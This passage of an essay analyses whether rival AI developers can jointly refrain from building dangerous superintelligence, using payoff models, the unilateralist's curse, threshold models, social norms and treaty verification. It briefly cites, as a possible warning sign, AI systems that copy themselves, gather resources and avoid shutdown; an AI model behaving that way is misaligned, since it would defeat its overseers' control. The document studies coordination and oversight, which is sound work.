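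The American and Chinese governments mostly talk about each other. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. China has called the American companies' proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Neither position shows how large either government thinks the danger is.

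### Putting opposed forecasters in a room

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether argument can resolve this disagreement. In a study it published in 2024, 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, spent weeks reading, debating and trying to work out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

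The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent testers that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether testers had found this would be expected to narrow the twenty-point gap by about one percentage point.

This looks much more like a difference in priors than a difference in information. The study was small, though, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so they were further apart than most AI executives seem to be. The groups were also much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Part of the disagreement is therefore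 about timing. This is little help to a developer deciding about the next system, because a sceptic who expects trouble in 300 years has no reason to stop now.

### Different numbers, same choice

Developers don't need to agree on the danger to make the same choice. Suppose one puts it at 12% and the other at 90%. Both estimates are above the 10% threshold, so each developer prefers restraint if the other refrains. The first needs to be 81% sure that the other will refrain, but the second needs to be only about 1% sure, which makes it a far more dependable partner than another developer at 12%. Publishing this particular disagreement would therefore make joint restraint easier.

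By this standard, Amodei's and Musk's public estimates agree well enough, while LeCun's falls on the other side. Researchers may also agree more about what to do than about the size of the risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

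However, the threshold differs from person to person. A developer who accepts the 20% figure still builds if it thinks catastrophe is only three times as bad as winning is good, while a developer at 5% who thinks it is more than 19 times as bad would refrain if its rival did. In these formulas, doubling the odds of catastrophe has the same effect as doubling how bad it is compared with the prize, so in principle the importance of each disagreement depends only on how widely people differ. The worried and sceptical forecasters ended up with odds about 200-fold apart, and it would take an enormous difference in values to offset that.

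Disagreements over values are harder to settle in one respect, because Aumann's theorem has no equivalent for them. Two people can share everything they know about AI and still care differently about dying, money or who governs the world. It therefore made sense for the national security survey to cover both risk and tolerance. Its foreword gives the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to weigh the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether the risk was worth taking.

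New evidence can also lead people to support the same action without making them agree about the risk. Suppose A and B accept that a certain test would raise an alarm for 80% of catastrophic systems and 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, A's estimate of the probability that the system is catastrophic would rise from 20% to 67% and B's from 5% to 30%, and both would want joint restraint. After a clean result, their estimates would fall to about 5% and 1%, and both would want to build. They could agree on this test in advance while still disagreeing about almost everything else.

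A visible accident could have the same effect, though less neatly. To move B over the 10% threshold, the accident would only have to be a little more than twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. For a forecaster at 0.12%, it would have to be about 90 times as likely. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, after a week of public alarm, the heads of four leading American AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. Opinions can evidently move together, at least in one country, though Berkowitz saw nothing similar in China.

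Any plan that relies on a warning also assumes that one will arrive in time. The national security practitioners disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. People may also interpret the same event differently. A developer who expects AI to be safe can blame an accident on a careless engineer and leave their estimate of the danger unchanged.

### Reasons to think the danger is small

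The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann that people may ignore information because it is unpleasant. Few people have more reason to do so than those who build AI, because their fortunes, their careers and probably their opinion of themselves depend on continuing. Near the threshold, very little self-deception is needed to change the decision, since an executive whose honest estimate would be 12% only has to lower it to 9%.

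Suspicion of bias hinders agreement even when no one is biased. If A thinks money explains B's 5%, it learns nothing from the figure, and the exchange that Aumann described never starts. B can be just as suspicious of A's alarm. When the American companies endorsed a slower pace, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies themselves.

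But the heads of AI companies generally don't give low estimates of the danger. Amodei and Musk both put it well above the median researcher's estimate of 5%. Some company heads went into AI because they were worried about it, and calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

Wishful thinking may have a larger effect on each developer's view of its *own* system. Suppose each developer thinks a rival's system would have a 20% chance of being catastrophic but its own would have only a 5% chance, because its people are more careful. Building alone is then worth 0.5. If the rival builds, joining the race is worth −1.05 on average and staying out is worth −2.6. So both build, although both would be better off if neither did. Each could sincerely warn the public about the danger of AI, and each would know that the other was sincere.

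General warnings make this worse. If both developers raise their estimate of the danger from the rival's system to 40% and leave the estimate for their own at 5%, the advantage of joining the race grows from 1.55 to 2.35. An outside body that tested both developers' systems by the same method might change their choice, provided each developer would believe a bad result about its own system.

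## A minority willing to take the risk

So far, the developers who built despite the danger mostly did so because they doubted each other. Premise 5 concerns developers who would build even if every rival had stopped, or who are convinced that some rival never will. Von Wendt's own standard is that nobody able to build an uncontrollable AI should want to. Premise 5 is weaker and requires only that the other developers keep holding back even if a few do not. Whether they can depends on why those few would build, how many there are, and how soon they could do it.

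### Four reasons to build anyway

A developer may think the danger is small. With the running example's payoffs, any developer who puts it below 10% does better to build alone, even if they have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. He reportedly remarked that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

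Another developer may agree that the danger is 20% but want to win badly enough to risk it. Desperation can have the same effect. The running example gives everyone 0 if nobody builds, but a company close to bankruptcy, a government losing a war or a billionaire with a fatal illness may expect something much worse. If joint restraint is worth −5 to one of them, building alone is better as long as the danger is below 60%. If it is worth −9, as bad as the catastrophe itself, building alone is better at any danger below 100%.

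Finally, a developer may want nobody to build but believe that others will. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed.

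Evidence of danger might have stopped Austin, but Rotblat already understood the danger and lacked reliable news about Germany. Neither kind of information would do much to stop someone who is desperate or values winning above almost everything. Such a person would need a better alternative, such as a share of the winner's gains. Outsiders may struggle to tell these motives apart, because a developer with any of them can say that its rivals leave it no choice.

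### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues show that a group of well-meaning people will act too often if any one of them can act alone, even if nobody is selfish, desperate or afraid. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated what the item is worth.

In their model, N agents each estimate the value of some initiative to everyone, with independent random errors, and go ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the initiative is in fact harmful, and let f be the chance that one agent mistakes it for a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then

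1 − (1 − f)^N.

In the case of AI, suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 20%, and each company would think it right to build if it estimated the risk at below 10%. If the companies' estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points, each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that it should build.

| Companies | At least one wants to build | A majority wants to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
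| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.4% |

None of these companies has to be biased for this to happen. As their number grows, their average estimate of the risk becomes more accurate, but the lowest estimate gets further from the truth, and whether anyone builds depends on the lowest estimate. The figures depend on the companies making independent errors, and AI companies probably share some mistakes. If they shared all of them, the chance that at least one of eleven companies got it wrong would be no higher than for a single company, but any mistake would be made by all eleven.

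Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for the agents to pool their data and reasoning, though the previous section gave reasons to doubt that this would settle an argument about AI. Sharing the data may also be the dangerous act itself, as it would be for scientists who had found a way to make a deadlier virus.

An agent can also correct for the curse on its own, much as experienced bidders offer less than they think an item is worth. A decision to go ahead only makes a difference when everyone else has decided not to, so the agent should ask how good the initiative is likely to be *given that* all the others have judged it bad. In one of the paper's examples, the true values of initiatives average zero and vary as much as the agents' errors do. An agent acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate of at least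 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least 1. A company that is alone in wanting to build should likewise suspect that it has made a mistake. According to the paper, though, people probably can't do the full calculation in practice.

Under the third remedy, people keep their own beliefs but defer to the group when they act, or "comply in action, defy in thought". They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act or, if a vote is impossible, act only if they think a majority would approve. For five companies, a binding vote would cut the chance of a mistake from 58% to 3%. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen company decide for all five would cut it to 16%; the paper's example of an arbitrary choice is the tallest person in a group.

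It is harder to say who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought acting was a bad idea. Researchers who stayed away from advanced AI because it frightened them would have no say, and neither would the billions of people affected. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the other voters might fairly exclude a participant who votes but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding a reckless AI company may be fair, but it would not stop the company from building the technology.

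The authors also concede that history seems to be full of people who acted alone and turned out to be right, which counts against their proposal. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession and argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. That argument is a reasonable defence of whistleblowers and eccentric inventors, whose failures the world survived, but it doesn't apply well to building an AI system that might kill everyone, because no later success could make up for one failure.

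A more serious limitation for AI is that all these remedies are meant for people acting for the common good. A company that builds AI because it wants to win has not misjudged anything and would have no reason to accept the vote.

### How fear of a few reaches the rest

A careful developer may race merely because it suspects that one of its rivals is reckless. If each of n other developers has an independent 5% chance of racing whatever anyone else does, the chance that none of them will is 0.95 to the power n. The careful developer can compare this with its required assurance, which is 44% at a danger of 20% and 81% at a danger of 12%.

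| Other developers | Chance that none races regardless | Enough at 20% danger? | Enough at 12% danger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | yes | yes |
| 3 | 86% | yes | yes |
| 4 | 81% | yes | just short |
| 9 | 63% | yes | no |
| 16 | 44% | just short | no |

The calculation is only an illustration, and it treats all the others as one rival. If several reckless developers would also race each other, building is slightly less attractive, and four others would narrowly pass at a danger of 12%. The 5% chance of each developer being reckless is arbitrary. If that chance were 10%, eight others would be too many even at a danger of 20%.

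The table also leaves out developers who aren't reckless but build anyway. Some might build because they fear the reckless ones, and others because they fear the developers who build out of fear. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models this with two countries that each know how eager they are to arm but not how eager the other is. Under some conditions in the model, both countries are certain to arm, however rare truly aggressive countries are.

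The same can happen to two developers. Suppose each knows its own estimate of the danger but knows only that its rival's estimate is between 9.5% and 19.5%, with every value equally likely.

1. A developer whose estimate is below 10% builds regardless. The chance that the rival is such a developer is 5%.
2. A developer at 10.4% needs about 96% assurance but can have at most 95%, so it builds too. So does anyone below about 10.5%, which raises the chance that the rival builds to about 10%.
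3. That puts off everyone below 11.0%. The cutoff then rises to 11.5%, 12.2%, 13.2% and 15.0%, and in the next round it passes 19.5%.

Both therefore build, although 95% of possible developers would rather that neither did. Private test errors spread doubt in a similar way, but in that case each developer knew that its rival's estimate was close to its own. Here the two estimates are unrelated, and doubt spreads because so many possible rivals have estimates near the 10% threshold. If the estimates instead ranged from 9% to 29%, 5% of developers would still be below 10%, but the doubt could stop spreading at estimates of about 11%. About nine in ten developers could then hold back. So raising the estimates of developers just above 10% may protect restraint better than persuading the last few below it.

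Talking can also break the chain. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, promises of peace come only from countries with little wish to arm and from the few aggressive ones. A country with a middling wish to arm mostly wants to do the same as its rival, so it does better to announce that it will arm, because then it knows what to expect. If the aggressive countries are rare enough, the peaceful ones can rely on the promises, even though every country wants the other side to stay unarmed, which Aumann argued would lead them all to promise peace and none to believe it. The chance of an arms race then falls close to zero.

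This equilibrium is delicate, and executives are unlikely to find it by calculation. But it suggests that a company that admits it will keep building may help by making other companies' promises easier to believe. The aggressive few can still exploit that trust, as Hitler did in 1935 when he signed an agreement with Britain limiting Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention of keeping to it.

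### Who could build it, and how soon

Most people who might be reckless enough to build a dangerous AI lack the means, so the relevant group is the developers at or near the frontier. This group is larger than the four or five companies usually mentioned. In late May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, published scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all had models that scored at least 155. Three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, scored between about 150 and 152. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership amid paid influencer*, also lists models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the serious competition. Adding xAI and Amazon brings the total to about eleven developers.

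If a developer faces ten others, each with a 5% chance of being reckless, it can be about 60% sure that none of them is. By the simple calculation above, that is enough for restraint only if the danger is above about 16%.

The order also changes quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October scores from another index. Moonshot's new model scored 55, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53.

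Moonshot's model matters for another reason, because it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make it work and run or modify it. Estimates of how far such models trail the best closed ones vary with the test:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.
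- Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May.
- In hacking ability, the British government's AI institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven.
- *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot practise for.

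The private tests probably measure general ability better, so the real gap may be more than half a year. All of these figures compare released models, and a leader may have a stronger model that it hasn't released.

A lead gives careful developers time. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and nobody has yet reached the dangerous level. It can stop for up to three months, or work at half speed for six, before a rival at full speed catches up. During that time it doesn't need to trust its rivals, only to know how far they have got, which requires verification but not enforcement. Amodei has made a related argument about the American lead over China. But three months, or even ten, is little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years. A lead also doesn't protect against a reckless developer that is level with the careful one.

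A leader that paused would keep its lead longer if followers could not advance without it. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If followers depend on this, a pause by the leader slows them down as well. She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes how critics in China took two quiet months for Chinese models, after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, as a sign that the accusation was true. She Zongming thinks the critics were wrong, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro while those defences were in place. Moonshot credits its progress to its own changes to the model's design. One release doesn't settle how much followers depend on the leader, but it is a reason not to count on them stopping when the leader does.

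Computing power is a firmer barrier for newcomers, who would have to buy or rent a great deal of it and might need years to catch up. It is less of a barrier for companies already close behind. Epoch AI's figures, which include a GPT-5 estimate it marks as speculative, suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well less than six months later. A shortage of computing power can still limit how many customers these companies serve. In July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run short of capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

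Once a company releases a model's weights, others can run or modify it without training their own. If doing so were the dangerous step, rather than training a new model, the number of capable actors could jump from about eleven to thousands. If each of a thousand groups had a 0.1% chance of being reckless, there would be a 37% chance that none of them was, which is too low for restraint if the danger is 20%. A few companies may be able to coordinate over training, but they can't recall a model that others have downloaded.

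### The laggard that races because the leader stops

A leading developer that slows down may also give one that is behind a reason to speed up. Roussel and colleagues call this the Subversion world in their model, where "pausing" means developing slowly and safely.

Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. (This corresponds to a capability gap of 0.2 and a technological uncertainty of 0.1.) The winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader's payoff comes first:

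| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Whatever the other does, the leader does better to pause and the laggard does better to race. The leader will probably win anyway, and racing would risk turning its win into a disaster. Against a pausing leader, racing raises the laggard's chance of finishing first from 12% to 38%. The laggard stood to lose almost everything, so that gain is worth a 15% chance of disaster if it wins.

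Roussel and colleagues' formulas give this result when the catastrophe's severity is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Both players race below that range and pause above it. The running example's severity of 4 is just above the range, but its players would move into Subversion if the gap grew to more than about 0.33, when the laggard's chance in an even contest is below 4%. So a bigger lead gives the leader more time but can also make the laggard more reckless, since it has less to lose by taking the risk.

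Even so, the leader's pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to just under 6%. If both raced, the risk would be 15%, but when the leader pauses, the laggard wins only 38% of the time and causes a catastrophe in 15% of those wins. One actor's refusal to hold back therefore need not make everyone else's restraint pointless, at least while the leader can still win without racing. If pausing meant certain defeat against a racing laggard, the leader in this example would race too.

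The laggard takes the risk because it otherwise expects to lose everything, so the leader can weaken that motive by promising to share. In this example, the laggard would pause if a safe defeat were worth at least about a third as much as a win. But it would have to believe the promise, and a leader about to gain overwhelming power may struggle to make a credible one.

### When a few people change what everyone does

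In the Subversion example, the leader did not race even though the laggard did. In other groups, cooperation collapses as soon as one member defects, and it can be hard to tell in advance which groups will do this.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes each person in a crowd by a threshold, the share of the crowd that must be rioting before that person joins in. In one example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot alone, one will riot if one other does, one if two others do, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needed one, the first still breaks a window, but nobody follows. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds differ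 by one person.

Five AI companies with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would all break an agreement in the same way. If the second company could tolerate one cheat, only the first would break it. A diplomat with limited time might therefore do better to reassure the second most eager company than to plead with the most eager. This works only if one cheat is tolerable, for example because the cheat is far behind or has crossed an agreed line well short of the real danger. In the basic version of the running example, every developer's threshold is at most 1, because once one developer is certain to build, building is the best reply for all the others.

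Restraint can also spread this way, but someone has to start. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that if everyone in a group is waiting for one other person to act, nobody will. In their simulations, a little randomness in people's behaviour can start such a group acting without a leader, and this is more likely in larger groups. Eleven companies are a small group, so one of them would probably have to choose to slow down first.

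In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many determined people it takes to change what a group does. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched, lost money if they didn't, and then moved on to new partners. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who insisted on a different name.

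In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up a quarter or slightly more, most of the others switched, and in some groups everyone did. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold can vary. In their model, it depends on how far back people remember and rises slightly if people are attached to the old convention.

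A reckless minority of AI developers can be much smaller than 25%, because one company can cause a catastrophe without persuading anyone, whereas the confederates in the experiment had to persuade people to switch. A cautious minority has the harder task, since it must persuade other developers, and this is harder than the experiment suggests. Neither name was better than the other, so participants gained by switching as soon as enough of their partners had. A developer facing a 5% danger would not gain by switching to caution just because enough others had.

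The result is more useful for practices that companies benefit from sharing. Three of the eleven developers would make up about a quarter. If those three always let outsiders test a model before its release, customers and insurers might come to expect it, and a company that refused would have to explain why. A committed quarter of the researchers at one company might similarly change what their colleagues consider normal, but they would have to be as stubborn as the confederates, who had no pay to lose by holding out.

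## Norms that hold without a punisher

Suppose the developers have all stopped, and each knows that the others have. Premise 6 requires this to last, perhaps for many years, with no authority to punish a breach. The drivers in von Wendt's example do something similar at red lights, but they have two reasons for stopping, and only one of them holds without enforcement.

### Conventions and norms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes David Lewis's account of conventions as self-perpetuating solutions to recurring coordination problems. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. Nobody has to force British drivers to keep left, for example, because a driver who keeps right will probably be the first person hurt.

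Stopping on an empty road is a social norm, which depends on what drivers expect of each other. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri says that these expectations are enough for some people, while others also need to believe that someone might punish them, if only with a disapproving look.

Such norms apply when people are tempted to take advantage of each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates. A player who follows a norm of cooperation, and expects the other to follow it too, most prefers joint cooperation, so for that player the game becomes an assurance game. But if the other player defects, the norm follower goes back to acting selfishly.

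The 10% threshold in the running example separates the two kinds of rule. At a danger of 20%, a developer that built while its rival held back would get −1 instead of 0, so restraint largely sustains itself once both expect it. (It isn't quite a convention in Lewis's sense, because he required an alternative that would also be a convention. Racing isn't one, since a racing developer would still like its rivals to stop, whereas drivers in France want everyone else to keep right.) At 5%, the same developer would gain 0.5 by building, so restraint can only be a norm.

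Guilt might deter developers even without a punisher. Suppose a developer that puts the danger at 5% would feel guilty about building while its rival held back, and that this guilt would be as strong as its enjoyment of winning. Building alone is then worth −0.5. But the developer still loses 0.95 by holding back if the rival builds, so it needs to be about 66% sure that the rival will hold back before it does the same. If the guilt is twice as strong, it needs to be about 39% sure. Even with a strong norm, developers therefore still need some trust in each other.

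The same agreement can be a convention for one developer and a norm for another who thinks the danger is smaller. It can also change from one to the other over time. If safety research lowered everyone's estimate of the danger from 20% to 5%, an agreement that had been self-enforcing would need support, even though most of the public would probably still find a 5% risk alarming.

Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms, because people who break them act against everyone's wishes, including their own, and others respond with reproach or distrust. Bicchieri thinks this is especially likely when a breach harms other people. For example, hunters who need everyone's help to catch a stag may start to punish anyone who leaves to chase a hare. Restraint among AI developers would probably gain the support of a norm too, since a breach endangers everyone.

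Social norms have a weakness that moral rules lack. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, points out that "others did it" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm. Someone may reasonably stop paying their dues when nobody else pays, but a soldier can't excuse murdering prisoners by saying that the whole unit did it. Musk gives the same kind of excuse as the person who stops paying dues when he explains that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. AI executives can now say this in public without much embarrassment, but the excuse would no longer work if people came to see building a dangerous superintelligence as they see murder.

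People also find ways to avoid a norm without openly breaking it. *The Rules We Live By* describes the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving people in Uganda who repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and expect a favour in return. An AI company could similarly avoid a norm against building superintelligence by calling its system something else, or by not running the test that would show what it had built.

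### When the players will meet again

People often keep agreements they are tempted to break because they expect to deal with each other again. The Encyclopedia gives an example from the economist Robert Sugden in which two academics swap houses every summer. Each would rather not clean up before leaving, but whoever leaves a mess can expect to find one next year.

The condition for this to work is simple. Let T be what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates, R what each gets from joint cooperation, and P what each gets from joint defection. The discount factor, δ, is the probability that there will be another round. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then defect for ever. Defecting gains a player T − R at once but costs R − P in every later round, and on average there will be δ/(1 − δ) of those. Cooperation is therefore stable if

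δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

At a danger of 5%, the payoff is 0.5 for defecting alone (T), 0 for mutual cooperation (R) and −0.45 for mutual defection (P). If developers could play that game repeatedly, they could cooperate whenever the chance of another round was at least 53%. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that frequent interaction can make up for impatience, because players notice and answer a defection sooner. In this game, the rivals punish each other without needing an authority to do it.

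Developers can't play that game repeatedly, because the one that builds the first superintelligence either wins or causes a catastrophe, and in both cases its rival loses the chance to retaliate.

Retaliation can still deter smaller breaches, such as a training run slightly over an agreed limit. Suppose a developer gains 0.02 from such a breach, then loses 0.02 in every later year because of its rival's response. If the contest has a 90% chance of continuing each year, the developer loses 0.18 on average from the response, so the breach leaves it worse off. But the run might produce the decisive system, which is worth 0.5 to its builder at a danger of 5%. If the chance of that exceeds about 24%, the developer expects to gain from the breach overall.

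If the danger is 20%, the decisive system is worth −1 to its builder, so the possibility of producing it is another reason to keep to the limit. Repeated play is therefore least reliable among developers who think the danger is small, and they most need a restraint other than fear.

A known deadline would make cooperation harder. If everyone knew which training run would be decisive, developers below the threshold would all plan to cheat on that run, since nobody could retaliate afterward. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating one run earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to each run before that, so the agreement would fail from the start. In practice nobody knows which run will be decisive. Bicchieri also notes that even selfish players may cooperate for a while if they aren't certain that the others are selfish.

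### Work that nobody can see

Rivals can retaliate only against what they notice. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can fairly easily show inspectors what a known team is doing, but can hardly prove that no other team exists.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention has no inspectors, partly because, according to Harack and colleagues, the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments did not agree to ban chemical weapons until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. A secret superintelligence would threaten its maker's rivals far more than either kind of weapon, so governments would presumably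 insist on at least as much verification.

Advanced AI chips are countable and come from few factories, which helps inspectors. The more of a country's chips they can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴.

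However, better methods keep reducing the number of chips a hidden project needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, inspectors would be looking for clusters of chips one twenty-seventh as large after three years. The plan therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to count than chips. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which would be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

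### What inspectors can do when nobody punishes

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a country that restrains itself alone may still face the same dangers from other countries' systems, and will have weakened its own AI industry. Inspections help with this problem even if no penalty follows. Harack and colleagues list three purposes of verification: to detect violations so that others can enforce the agreement, to deter violations, and to let those who comply prove it. Detection is still useful without an enforcer, because discovering a secret project gives its rivals time to respond.

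Let d be the probability that inspectors expose a secret project early enough for the other developer to start its own and have an even chance of winning. A developer that holds back is then less likely to lose to a cheat, and a developer that cheats is more likely to end up in a race. The two effects together multiply the required assurance by 1 − d, so a developer does better to refrain if

q ≥ (1 − d)(1 − p) / (9p).

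| Danger (p) | No inspections | Half of secret projects caught in time | Nine in ten caught in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | never enough | never enough | 21% |
| 12% | 81% | 41% | 8% |
| 20% | 44% | 22% | 4% |

When developers put the danger at 12% or 20%, even mediocre inspections make trust much easier. More surprisingly, inspections can also sustain restraint at 5%, where developers face a prisoner's dilemma and seeing a rival comply does not by itself give them a reason to do the same. Inspections can work there because building takes time, so a rival who finds out can start building too. A developer gets 0.5 if it builds alone but −0.45 if inspectors catch it and its rival responds by building. Joint restraint therefore becomes stable once the chance of being caught exceeds 53%. For developers who put the danger at only 1%, that threshold rises to 91%.

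All of this depends on catching the project in time. For nuclear weapons, breakout time is roughly how long a country would need to build a bomb, and Harack and colleagues note that it affects how often inspectors must check. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan leaves breakout time rather short, because AI chips would still exist. If governments scrapped the chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

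Relying on the rival's response is also dangerous, because that response is to join a race that could kill everyone. A false alarm could start that race by mistake. Scher and colleagues instead propose inspections to find secret violations, and export controls, diplomatic pressure, sanctions and possibly stronger measures against a government that openly breaks the agreement. Without those penalties, other governments would know about an open violation but could do little except build too.

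Harack and colleagues conclude that solving social dilemmas takes "both verification and enforcement", while Ikaxas thinks a treaty between countries that are sure of each other needs no enforcement. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Harack and colleagues are discussing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and count a rival's retaliation in later rounds as punishment. The two positions are fairly close for developers who fear the technology, but not for those who don't.

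In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One obstacle is that companies and governments want to keep their work secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each side could inspect the code that would run on the others' private data, and saw only the results. Harack thinks such tools are probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, but would not rely on them to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to break them.

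### Staff, customers and suppliers

People who break norms are often penalized even where no law applies. Bicchieri lists gossip, blacklisting, ridicule and ostracism among the informal penalties, and guilt and shame can have the same effect. An AI company that broke an agreement might lose employees, customers or suppliers.

If the danger is 5%, these losses would have to add up to more than half the value of winning. Lost business is unlikely to be worth that much to a company that expects to own a superintelligence. Resignations also deter less than they seem to, because if every rival has stopped, a company that loses half its researchers and takes twice as long will still finish first. Employees who leave can do more by telling others what the company is doing, so that its rivals and governments can respond.

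Suppliers have more leverage because they could stop a project altogether. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. But a supplier that refused to deal with a large AI company would give up a lot of revenue, and the company could keep using the chips it already had. Suppliers that agreed to refuse together might also break competition law.

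Competition law could prevent developers from agreeing to pause. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that all leading developers pause certain work whenever one of them finds that a model has sufficiently dangerous abilities. To reduce the legal problem, they suggest that a single auditor could test several developers' models and notify all the developers when a model fails.

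In the voluntary version of this scheme, only public pressure would hold developers to the pause, and by default nobody would monitor them. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest whistleblower programmes, or an outside body with the right to see documents and interview employees. They are right to worry about monitoring because, according to *The Rules We Live By*, people who follow a norm out of fear or a wish to please tend to stop when nobody can see them, and only those who accept the norm as legitimate carry on.

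### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists once paused research voluntarily, with very little monitoring. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to postpone two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

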